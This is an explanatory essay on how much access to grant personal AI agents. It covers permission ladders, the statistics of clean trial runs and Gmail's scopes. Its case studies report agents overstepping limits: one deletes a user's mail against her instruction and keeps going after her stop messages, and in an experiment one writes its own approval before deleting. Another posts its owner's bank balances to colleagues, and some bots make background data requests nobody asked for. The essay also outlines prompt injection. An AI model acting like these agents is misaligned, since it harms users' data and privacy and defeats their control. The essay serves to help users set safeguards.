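# When to give a personal AI agent more access: permission ladders and the evidence from trial runs

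## What a permission ladder is and what a clean trial run shows

A permission ladder is an ordered set of access levels for an AI agent, ranging from only reading data to acting on its own. The user starts the agent at a low level, then moves it up as its record improves or down when something goes wrong. People who use agents for email, calendars, files or money use some form of permission ladder, even if they don't call it that, and they usually decide on each step after watching only a few runs.

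One of them has an agent that reads her inbox and writes replies, which she checks and sends herself. She has found nothing wrong with any of its 20 drafts. Checking takes time, and she would now like the agent to send its own mail. Whether the 20 drafts justify that depends partly on what access she would be giving it, and partly on how often it could still make mistakes after 20 clean drafts, which is more often than the record suggests.

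*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions within some environment. Here the environment is a mailbox. "Handling email" is too broad to permit or refuse as a whole, so it helps to divide the work into action classes, each a kind of action on a kind of resource, such as archiving newsletters or sending mail to clients. The control system in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) keeps a separate record for each pair of resource and action, so an add-on may be free to write documentation in one code repository but never allowed to open a file of passwords. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, instead defined the classes by consequence, for people with no software background: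 spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and opening private information. Those four are easy to understand, but "sending" covers both a note to a friend and a letter to the tax office.

A trial run is a task that the user gives the agent partly to learn whether to give it more access, and a clean run is a trial run in which she found no failure. A run can therefore count as clean only because she checked it carelessly. She has to decide what counts as a failure before she starts counting. For email, it might be any draft she would have regretted sending, such as one with a wrong recipient, a false statement, or a promise she did not mean to make. If she corrected a wrong date in three of the 20 drafts, her record is 17 clean runs and three failures, even if she remembers all 20 as good.

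### Reach and approval

Each level, or rung, of the ladder sets what the agent can reach and who approves its actions. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call the first agency and the second autonomy. The Knight essay illustrates the difference with an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, so it has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

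Ladders that look like a single scale often mix what an agent can do with how freely it can act alone. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes five levels for personal agents: read, draft, send, execute (running code, calling paid services) and commit (spending money, signing, deleting). The agent moves up through verified performance, but at the top level the user must approve every action. The agent can therefore do the most at the level where it has the least freedom to act alone. This design is sensible, and it shows that an agent's level doesn't fully describe its permissions.

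Four rungs recur throughout the subject, and they differ a good deal in what the user gets to see.

In read-only mode the agent can look at data but cannot change it. The user sees its answers and summaries, and perhaps a log of what it opened. She can check a summary against the original message, but she will not easily notice what the agent overlooked or learn where the data went. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, surveyed another 115, and found much the same limit. People understood the outputs, changes and logs they could inspect, but were far less sure about the decisions and data use behind them. Almost all of those who answered the questions on permissions (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, yet 58.9% would never let an agent into their email or other personal information.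 The risk of read-only access depends on what the agent can read. Yan makes the same distinction with a bank record, which the agent may only read but which contains sensitive financial data.

In draft-only mode, the agent prepares messages or changes, and the user sends or applies them. This is the best rung for learning about an agent. The user sees the whole product, including recipients and attachments, before it has any effect, so she loses only a minute to a mistake and learns something from it. This limit is hard to enforce. Google's developer reference describes Gmail's compose permission as "Manage drafts and send emails", so an agent with permission to draft is also technically able to send. Only separate software between the agent and Gmail can keep it to drafts. An instruction in the prompt is not enough, and Su likewise insists that the permission check belongs in the software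 through which the agent calls its tools.

Confirm-each mode lets the agent carry out actions itself, but only after the user approves each one. The value of this check depends on how much of the action the approval request shows. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had approved an action expecting one thing and watched the agent do another. People also pay less attention when they have to approve many routine actions, a problem known as approval fatigue. And a product may give users less control than a setting's label suggests. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission, but it created an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action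 that a permission covered and gave users no way to approve any in advance.

An unattended action is one the agent takes without prior approval. The user sees only traces of it, such as the sent folder, a log if the product keeps one, or a puzzled reply from a client. She learns of a failure after it has had its effect, if at all. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025 and found detailed records of actions in ten of them. A clean run in unattended mode may therefore mean only that nobody has complained yet, while in draft-only mode it means that she looked at the work and found it good.

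### Five roles for the user

The Knight essay covers the same subject from the user's side. It describes a hypothetical case in which the agent, its model, its tools and the request for a research report all stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

As an **operator**, the user does the planning, opens the browser and code editor herself, and asks the agent for a summary or a search term. As a **collaborator**, she edits the agent's plan, keeps some tasks, hands over others, and can take over the agent's work at any time. A **consultant** has less control. The agent leads, and the user comments, answers questions and asks for changes, but may not be able to edit the work directly. An **approver** is involved only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot get past, such as a login page, or when a consequential action needs approval. An **observer** can only read the activity log and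 press an emergency off-switch.

These roles do not match the rungs exactly. In draft-only mode, the email user is an operator or a collaborator. In confirm-each mode, she is an approver, though a much busier one than the essay describes, because she has to approve every action. Once she lets the agent send some kinds of mail unattended, she is close to an observer for that mail, except that she can still revoke the permission without shutting the agent down.

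The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a mediocre one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented ran on three families of models, yet the chat assistants were at the essay's lowest three levels of autonomy and the browser agents were at the top two. Even a single product can span most of the levels, depending on which mode the user picks. So a better model is not in itself a reason to give an agent more autonomy. It may well fail less often, but somebody still has to check whether it does so in the user's mailbox.

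Safin and Balta accept the distinction but argue that the two can't vary freely in practice. An agent that does more alone gives people fewer chances to correct it, so it should have less reach. They think an agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings is viable with almost no supervision, because it can't alter official records. An agent that writes to those records is also viable if a person triggers each step. They doubt that an agent with both wide reach and no supervision is viable. Their reasoning is hard to fault, though they offer it as a qualitative sketch, without measurements.

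### Reversibility and severity

How much supervision an action needs depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. Safin and Balta distinguish changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, from those that are hard to undo, such as final submissions and payments. They add that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it. If an email goes to the wrong client, the user's approval doesn't make it any easier to take back. Archiving a newsletter is reversible, but deleting one is reversible only while the mail service keeps a copy. Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues about permissions, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files than do other things.

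Severity is the size of the harm if an action goes wrong. An irreversible action can do trivial harm, such as sending a lunch invitation to the wrong colleague. A deleted calendar entry is easy to restore, but restoring it doesn't help if nobody notices until the court hearing has passed. When an agent acts unattended, people are likely to notice its mistakes late, if at all. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) define risk in *Physical AI*, a survey about robots, as the likelihood of harm together with its severity, and the same definition applies to mailboxes. A record of clean runs is evidence only about the likelihood of harm.

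An attacker can also cause harm through prompt injection, by planting instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The agent then follows them as if they came from its user. Michael and Roesner regard this confusion of instructions with data as unavoidable in current agents. If an agent can only read and report to its owner, such an attack can do limited damage. If it can also send messages, anyone who knows the address where it receives them can try to exploit that ability.

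### What n clean runs rule out

The failure rate *p* is the true long-run share of actions in a class that go wrong. The user never observes *p*, only *n* clean runs. If the runs are independent and each fails with the same probability *p*, then one run comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that spoils one email in twenty would therefore get through her 20-run trial without a failure with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%.

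Raise *p* far enough, though, and the clean record becomes hard to credit. The usual convention puts the limit at 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

An agent with a failure rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) would produce n clean runs in a row less than one time in twenty. That figure is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence, and any lower rate remains possible. For five clean runs, 0.05^(1/5) is 0.549, so the bound is 45%. Five good drafts in a row are therefore compatible with an agent that fails almost half the time. For 20 clean runs, 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861, so the bound is 13.9%, or about one email in seven.

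The rule of three lets you estimate *p* in your head. Taking logarithms turns the equation into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | Upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

The shortcut gives a figure that is much too high for five runs but only slightly too high for 50. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 cases. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom had begun to report that keyhole operations had no deaths or complications because none had happened yet in a series of operations.

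After 20 clean runs, the upper bound of 13.9% is the highest failure rate that the record leaves open, not the probability that the next action fails. The true rate may be far lower. To estimate the probability that the 21st email fails, the user needs a view of which failure rates were plausible before the trial. If she had thought every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the probability would be 1/22, about 4.5%. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*) as a single best estimate, which gives 2%. Both estimates use the same 20 drafts and differ only because of their assumptions.

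Confusing a best estimate with an upper bound leads to bad decisions, some of them too cautious. Quigley and colleagues give the example of a hospital that changes its care for sepsis, where one case in 100 had been an avoidable death, and then sees no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives 6%, which makes the new care look six times worse than the old. Their own estimate is 0.8%, a slight improvement. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* contains a similar warning that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire when used in further calculations. A best estimate is therefore the better guide for choosing between two agents, but the upper bound is the right figure for deciding whether to let one of them send mail to clients, where the worry is how bad things could be. The user can compare that bound with her tolerance, the highest failure rate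 she is willing to accept for that class. The same formula, solved for *n*, gives the number of clean runs she would need.

All this assumes independent runs with a constant failure rate, which email tasks don't reliably provide. Gao and colleagues point out that robot trials sharing a setup or an operator may be correlated, and that an episode of 1,000 steps still counts as one trial. Similarly, 20 replies in a single thread about a meeting time are closer to one run than to 20. The count also has to include failures. If the agent got one draft wrong and then wrote 20 good ones, the record is one failure in 21 and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 21%, unless the user changed something in between that plausibly fixed the problem.

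The bound also doesn't cover conditions that the trial did not include, as Gao and colleagues note, and for the email user this is probably the largest gap. Her 20 drafts are evidence about wording and, so far as she checked, about recipients, but they did not test sending. In draft-only mode she decided whether and when each reply went out. An agent that sends on its own takes over those decisions, and it has no track record of making them. If none of the 20 messages it answered contained a planted instruction, she has learned nothing about how it handles one, and 200 more of the same kind would not help. She could let it send in confirm-each mode for a while, or let it answer unattended only where a mistake would do little harm, such as confirming meeting times with colleagues, and begin a new count there.

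## An inbox agent that passed weeks of trials and then deleted real mail

In February 2026, Summer Yue gave a personal AI agent access to her real inbox, and it began deleting her mail. The agent had worked on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Yue was director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job was to keep AI systems doing what people want. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through a chat app. Yue had taken roughly the precautions a careful user would, including testing it on the small inbox first and telling it to ask before acting.

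### From the toy inbox to the real one

On his weblog, Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's main posts about the incident and describes the screenshot she published. The agent had worked well on what she called her toy inbox. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that it was archiving old mail from some other accounts when she gave it another inbox. She asked it to check this one too and suggest what it would archive or delete, but added "don't action until I tell you to".

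The agent ran commands on Yue's Mac mini, and soon it was using them to move mail to the trash in bulk. One command, with the comment "Nuclear option", covered everything from before 15 February that was not on the agent's keep list. Yue saw this on her phone and asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini, "like I was defusing a bomb", and killed the processes there.

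Reports differ on how much mail she lost. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it removed hundreds of emails, archiving some rather than trashing them. The second account fits better with her stopping the agent while it was still running.

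Another user asked whether she had been testing the agent's limits on purpose or had made a rookie mistake. She replied that it was a mistake, in a post that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She said she had become overconfident because the workflow had run on her toy inbox for weeks, and that "real inboxes hit different". She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

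### How compaction can lose an instruction

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, its context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each step, the agent's software sends the model the session so far. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), this includes the user's messages, the model's responses, and the results of actions such as reading a file. For an inbox agent, those results are mostly emails, so every page of mail it opens makes the session longer.

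When the session gets close to the limit, the software has a model summarise the older part and replaces the original text with the summary. OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction*, a documentation page from around the time of the incident, adds that recent messages stay as they are. The model then works from the summary, the recent messages and whatever comes next. If the summary leaves out a sentence, the model no longer receives it, even though the user can still read it on her phone.

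Yue gave her rule before the agent opened any of the mail, so the rule was old text by the time the window filled up. The summary also has little room. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), sessions of 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average, to a few hundred tokens.

They also recreated the incident as an experiment. Their agent, which ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had a simulated mailbox of 460 emails, most of them from the archive of the energy company Enron. A scripted user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The mailbox held about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the session once it passed 100,000. The researchers ran this 20 times and continued each compacted session in five ways, each with a neutral message such as "Keep going", for a total of 100 continuations.

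The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted mail without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations. The rule survived in the summaries for 25 continuations, and the agent deleted mail in two of those (8%). It deleted mail in 28 of the 75 continuations whose summaries had lost the rule (37%). Losing the rule therefore made deletion much more likely, though the agent still deleted nothing in most of those cases.

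All this makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it is still only her account, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes the compaction claim to her. There is some evidence against her explanation. Gizmodo reports that when she confronted the agent afterwards, it replied that it remembered her rule and had violated it. If that were accurate, compaction had not removed the rule. But a model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence, and her question may well have supplied the rule again.

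Another possibility, which Yue raised, is that she missed a "be proactive" instruction when she earlier removed all the ones she could find from the agent's configuration files. The agent was also archiving mail elsewhere when it was given the new inbox, which may matter because a short summary could easily have merged the two jobs. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) similarly suggests that the agent went back to what it had been doing in the toy inbox.

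### Why more test-inbox runs would not have helped

If Yue is right about the cause, her trials missed the problem because the toy inbox was too small to fill the context window. Her instruction stayed in context throughout every run, so none of them tested what the agent would do after a compaction.

Suppose she had been more patient and collected 200 clean runs on the test inbox. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 1.5%, but only for sessions like those 200. Now suppose that 10% of sessions on real mail exceed the context window, and that she has tested none of them. Nothing in her record limits the failure rate in that part, so it could be as high as 100%. The overall bound is

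0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 11%

and it hardly moves however many short sessions she adds.

| Clean runs on the test inbox | Upper bound for short sessions | Upper bound overall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 22.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 10.1% |

Adding a few long test sessions would lower the bound far more. With 200 clean short runs and 20 clean long ones, the overall bound drops to about 3.3%. (To keep 95% confidence in the combined figure, this uses a 97.5% bound for each part, 1.8% for the short sessions and 16.8% for the long ones.) Assuming that only 10% of sessions are long is also generous for someone in Yue's position. If a full pass through her mailbox always overflows the context window, the test inbox never covered that kind of session and puts no limit on its failure rate.

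In the mailbox experiment, Wang and colleagues had 20 clean runs before compaction, which put an upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate. That bound did not apply after compaction, when the agent deleted mail in 30% of the continuations.

Summaries also lose more of a user's standing rules as sessions get longer. In sessions full of tool use, they kept up to about 90% of the rules at 10,000 tokens. For rules stated at the very start, the best open-model set-up tested kept 59% at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. A medium-sized test inbox that just triggered one compaction would therefore have been an easier test than the real mailbox.

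Yue might not have noticed the problem even in a longer trial if she had judged the agent by the quality of its suggestions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions given before a compaction. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They attribute the difference to the fact that an agent can work out from its own files what it is building, whereas a prohibition usually exists only in the conversation. On two of the standard coding and research tests, early and frequent compaction barely changed the scores of the models with the largest context windows. Yet in one of those tests, the first summary had lost an average of about one of the task's three rules, and the tenth had lost nearly two.

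The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. In that test, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of about 0.5 of the three rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Across the real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of all instructions, compared with the 17% average that Wang and colleagues report for their compactors, most of which used small or open models. Better models will probably reduce the problem further, but a user can't know where her agent falls in this range unless she tests it in long sessions.

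### An instruction with no software behind it

Yue wanted suggestions only, which is read-only mode, but she gave the agent full power to delete mail and told it not to. Its permissions already put it at the unattended-action level of the ladder, and only the model's compliance with her instruction kept it from acting unattended.

Repeating the instruction reduced deletions but didn't eliminate them. When the researchers in the mailbox experiment restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted mail in 13 of 100 continuations, down from 30. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and went ahead. In another, it asked for confirmation but called the delete tool in the same step, and it eventually deleted eight emails.

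The remedy OpenClaw offered has the same weakness. After the incident, the agent told Yue that it had written her rule into its memory as a hard rule and would in future show a plan and get explicit approval. The memory file survives compaction, as Tom's Hardware points out, so the agent is less likely to lose the rule, but it can still break it. Wang and colleagues built a more systematic version, in which a small model picks out the user's standing rules and attaches the list after each summary. More than 90% of the rules then survived, and in two-option test questions the model chose the permitted action 93% to 96% of the time. That is a large improvement for rules about tone or format, but the remaining failure rate is still high for an agent allowed to delete mail.

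A limit in software doesn't depend on the model's memory, and OpenClaw already had one. Its *exec-approvals.md*, from early 2026, describes a dialog that shows the user a command and offers "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny". If the user doesn't answer in time, the command does not run. The deletions in Yue's screenshot were commands of this kind, so a setup that required approval for each one would have held them back whether or not the agent remembered what she had said.

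It would have been tedious, though, because the agent also used commands to search her mail. She would have faced a request for every page of several hundred messages, and "Always allow" would have looked attractive. If that choice covers the whole Gmail program, it allows deletions as well as searches. A simpler limit for this job was Gmail's read-only permission, which is all an agent needs if it only makes suggestions. The agent could then have recommended deleting the wrong messages, but it could not have deleted them itself.

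OpenClaw's developers have since made compaction safer. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes a version that keeps a copy of the user's active request in the summary, even through repeated compactions. If the software can't fit everything in, it warns the user and switches to a "deliberately lossy" method, which may drop older details and pending requests. Routine compactions happen silently unless the user changes a setting. Yue's exact failure is probably less likely today, but her rule would still be text that the model might not follow.

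### The stop messages that did not count

OpenClaw had a stop control that worked from the phone, but Yue's messages apparently never triggered it. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that a message previously halted the agent only if it was the command "/stop" or exactly one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. Capitalization didn't matter, so "STOP" would have worked, but "STOP OPENCLAW" would not. If Yue was running that version, none of her four messages matched, and the software passed them to the model as ordinary conversation.

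The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", two of her messages word for word. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 list the third, "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). It looks very much as if the developers worked through her screenshot.

A longer list makes a match more likely, but the user still has to send a phrase from the list and nothing else, so "Stop, that's my real inbox" would not match. For processes that the agent has started in the background, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells the user to ask the agent to run a separate kill command. Stopping those processes therefore depends on the cooperation of the agent the user is trying to stop. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot included a comment about looping until everything old was gone, and a loop like that could keep deleting after the conversation had ended.

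Yue could have found all this out in a minute by telling the agent to stop halfway through a harmless job on the toy inbox. She had no reason to try, because the agent had worked properly for weeks. A stop control is needed only when something goes wrong, so a trial without problems doesn't test it.

### A trial that could have exposed the fault

*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the case came up on the main stage of Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, where the researcher Kate Crawford asked how anyone could make sure that such systems are "rigorously tested".

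The trial needs a full copy of the mailbox in a separate account, including the old newsletters and long threads that make the real one large. The copy contains real people's addresses, so the account must not be able to send mail. Deletion must be impossible too, but if the user removes the delete tool, she won't learn whether the agent would have used it. The tool should stay visible to the agent, and the software should refuse and log every call to it. Any run with a refused call counts as a failure, even though no mail is missing.

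The session must be long enough to compact, preferably more than once. The user can check this with OpenClaw's status command, which shows how many compactions a session has had. She can also force one with "/compact", but doing so early in a short chat would test the easy case, in which the rule usually survives. The agent should get the same instruction as in real use, once at the start, and after that only neutral messages such as "continue".

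One such session isn't enough. If an agent deletes mail in 30% of long sessions, as the one in the experiment did, there is a 70% chance that a single session won't reveal the fault. The chance that nine separate sessions all fail to reveal it is 0.7^9, or about 4%. If the rate is 13%, as it was after the researchers restated the rule, it would take 22 sessions to get that chance below 5%. Going through a whole mailbox 22 times is a lot of work for a tidier inbox, which is a good argument for removing the permission to delete and saving the long trials for agents that need that permission.

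The user can run the stop drill during any of these sessions. While the agent is busy, she picks up her phone and sends whatever she would write in a panic, then counts how many more commands run. If they don't stop, she tries the documented stop words. She should also try a method that doesn't go through the agent, such as revoking its access from her Google account, and note how long that takes. The drill is worth repeating after updates because the stop words can change. In February, "wait" was one of the six words that stopped OpenClaw, but it isn't on the current list.

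## A bank-reading agent that posted its owner's balances to colleagues

In October 2026 Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, wrote that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances in Slack, his company's chat tool. Mac had given the agent read-only access to his accounts, the lowest rung of the permission ladder. The agent never changed anything at the bank, but it could also write in Slack, which let it share the balances with his colleagues.

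*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells a Business Insider story about Mac, who set up an agent on Grok Bot, a product from Elon Musk's AI company. He called the agent his CFO and had it prepare a monthly report on his personal finances. He told it to report only to him, in a group chat of his agents called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent instead posted the report to "Exec-team", a channel in his company's Slack.

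The post appeared under Mac's name and gave his balance, his savings and his biggest expenses of the month. It also described in detail a home gym he was building in a barn, including the septic tank drains, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*. His head of product assumed Mac had meant to post the company's balance and told him so. When Mac confronted the agent, it replied "That's on me" and offered to delete the post if it was still up, though colleagues who had read it would still know the figures.

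The similar names probably explain why the agent picked the wrong place. It could make that mistake only because it had a Slack connection that Mac had not meant to give it. He had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, but all of them shared the same connections. Ancell (2026) reports in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* that they also shared one cloud computer. Although Mac's agents had different names and jobs, each had the permissions he had given to any of them.

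The owner had no clean runs to go on, because the agent failed the first time. Collecting 20 clean monthly reports would have taken 20 months. He could have run the report 20 times in an afternoon with made-up figures, but that test could have caught the mistake only if Slack was already connected. Without Slack, the agent would have had no wrong channel to choose, so all 20 runs could have been clean and he would have learned nothing about the mistake it later made.

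### Sources and destinations

An agent's permission is better defined as a combination of the sources it can read and the destinations it can write to. Everything the agent reads goes into the same context window and can end up in anything it writes. A read-only setting at the bank stops the agent from changing the account, but not from sharing the balance elsewhere.

Suppose the CFO agent reads the bank and writes to the private chat, while a second agent reads and writes in Slack. If the two have separate connections, data can move from the bank to the private chat or within Slack. If they share connections, data can also move from Slack to the private chat and from the bank to Slack. Consent screens typically cover one service at a time, so a user can approve every connection without ever considering that bank data could reach Slack.

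The number of combinations grows quickly. An agent that can read and write in three systems has nine, and connecting a fourth system adds seven more. For a bank, a mailbox and a work chat, this is one thing that could go wrong with each:

| The agent reads | and can make payments | and can send email | and can post in work chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Pays a bill from the wrong account | Sends the balance to a stranger | Posts the balance to colleagues |
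| Mailbox | Pays a forged invoice | Forwards one client's mail to another | Posts a doctor's letter to the team |
| Work chat | Takes a colleague's joke for a payment request | Sends internal discussion to a client | Copies a private channel into an open one |

Employers also have reason to care about this table. Heaton points out that an agent connected to a work mailbox can just as easily carry work information into a personal channel.

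Some of these combinations are much more dangerous than others. Tech Policy Press cites the security researcher Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for agents that have access to private data, read untrusted content and can communicate externally. Timms (2026) notes in *Gmail MCP Server* that a mailbox with permission to send has all three. The trifecta describes what an attacker needs, but Mac's balances got out without an attacker, because an accidental leak requires only private data and a destination.

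Sometimes an agent needs a risky combination of permissions to do its job, such as access to private information and the ability to message strangers. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, all without his knowledge. An agent that arranges pickups has to write to buyers and will at some point need the address, so Muse couldn't have done the job without both permissions. Confirm-each mode for any message containing the address would have required one tap from Robb per sale.

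Mac's agent had no such need. Its report had one reader and needed only one destination, so the safest arrangement would have been to connect the bank through an account or product with no link to Slack. A user can partly check whether her agents are separate by asking the one with bank access to post a harmless sentence in the work chat. If the sentence appears, the agents share connections. If the agent declines, she has learned less, because it may have been able to post and chosen not to, so she should also check the list of connections.

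"Read-only" access at the bank itself may also restrict an agent less than it seems to. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal agents active inside customers' accounts, and Heaton lists saved passwords among the ways agents get into other systems. An agent that logs in with the customer's password can generally do what the customer can do, so "read-only" is then just an instruction to the model, like the one Yue gave her inbox agent.

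After the incident Mac disconnected everything: Google, calendars, banking and payments. Disconnecting either the bank or Slack would have been enough to stop the agent from posting his balances there again. But he had just found out that his agents shared connections he believed were separate, and he couldn't quickly tell what other combinations of access they had. Removing every connection and adding them back one at a time is a reasonable response.

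### What Gmail's permissions can enforce

Gmail is a good example of how much of the ladder a service can enforce, because Google publishes exactly what each permission covers. An app asks for one or more scopes, each a defined kind of access, and the user accepts or refuses them. Google describes the main Gmail scopes roughly as follows.

| Scope | What it allows | Rung it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
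| metadata | View labels and headers, but not the body of a message | Read-only, without the text |
| readonly | View messages and settings | Read-only |
| compose | Manage drafts and send emails | None |
| send | Send email | None |
| modify | Read, compose and send, but not delete permanently without going through the trash | None |
| full access | Read, compose, send and permanently delete | None |

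Gmail has a read-only scope, and Google refuses any attempt to send or delete with it. No scope limits an agent to drafting, since the compose scope also permits sending. Timms found that most of the unofficial programs that connect agents to Gmail request the broader modify scope, which covers both reading and sending.

The limit therefore has to be in the software between the agent and Gmail, as it was in Google's own connector during its preview. In the spring of 2026, Google told developers to request the readonly and compose scopes for it, but the connector gave the agent only ten tools, for searching, reading, labelling and drafting. It had no send tool, which Timms describes as deliberate, so the agent could not use it to send email.

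This works only if the agent has no other route to Gmail, so the login token has to be stored where the agent can't read it. Otherwise, an agent that runs commands on the user's computer might find the token and use it to call Gmail directly, and Gmail would accept the request because the compose scope covers it.

A cruder method doesn't require trusting the connector. The user grants only the readonly scope, and Google enforces that limit. The agent writes its reply in the chat window, and she copies it into Gmail herself. The extra pasting seems worthwhile for someone who wants 20 trial drafts before deciding anything.

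### Google's controls for agents

On 24 November 2026 Google moved its connectors from preview to general release. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announces Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers for Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other services. MCP is an open standard that AI applications use to call outside tools. There is also a command-line version for agents that run in a terminal. Google promises "built-in user confirmations, audit logging, and admin controls" for both.

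The confirmations are a form of confirm-each mode for selected actions. Before an agent sends an email, changes a shared calendar event, updates or trashes a file, or opens shared data, a check outside the model, on Google's server, returns an approval form that the AI application shows to the user. Applications that can't display these forms connect to a different address, where Google offers only the tools and results that work without them.

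In organisations, administrators can control which agents connect, set the policy for user review, and log what the agents do. A user's approval never overrides an administrator's block. Heaton recommends starting with the list of apps that already have access, since people can often connect an agent to their work mail by clicking "Allow" without telling anyone.

Whether an agent can send mail through the new Gmail server depends on who built it. Google lists tools for sending, replying and forwarding, but *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) reports that Google's quota rules reserve them for partners, and that Anthropic's connector for Claude already advertises all three. An independent developer's agent can only leave drafts, even if the user has granted it the same scopes. It can't edit those drafts, so if the user asks for a correction, it has to create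 a second draft and leave the first in the folder, where she could send it by mistake.

From 1 February 2027, Google's terms will require AI agents to use these servers. Smith reports that direct calls to Gmail will still work, but more slowly and in breach of the terms. Draft-only mode will be the contractual default for most independent agents, though developers who break the contract will still be able to send email.

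When an agent combines Google's services with others, these controls cover only Google's part. Mac's report went from a bank to Slack, so a Google approval form would never have appeared. If the source had been his mailbox, there might well have been no form either, because Google's examples of sensitive actions don't include reading one's own mail. Any approval step would have had to come from Slack or the agent's own software.

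There is a case for requiring approval for some reads too. NewCore, a company that sells a control point for agents, gave Grok Bot to its staff and watched two of the bots for five days. Heaton reports that they made 31 requests to calendars, email, Slack and other services while nobody was talking to them, sometimes with the laptop shut. One owner had turned down the bot's offer of a morning check-in four times. None of the requests reached any data, because NewCore's software held each one for approval and nobody gave it. Grok Bot's maker replied that background check-ins were a built-in feature, and it has since added a setting that turns them off. NewCore has a product to sell, and all 31 requests were reads, but none appeared in the bots' chat history, so a user who judged the bots by their chats would not have known how often they tried to use her accounts.

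Asking the owner to approve every read would soon lead to approval fatigue. Read-by-read approval makes more sense for a few sources, such as a bank account that the agent needs once a month.

### Trials without an attacker

An agent that reads mail is exposed to prompt injection. Google advises users not to have it process messages from unverified sources, because doing so might let an attacker "modify, steal, or delete your data". That advice is hard to follow for an inbox, which routinely receives mail from strangers, and none of Gmail's scopes limits an app to particular senders.

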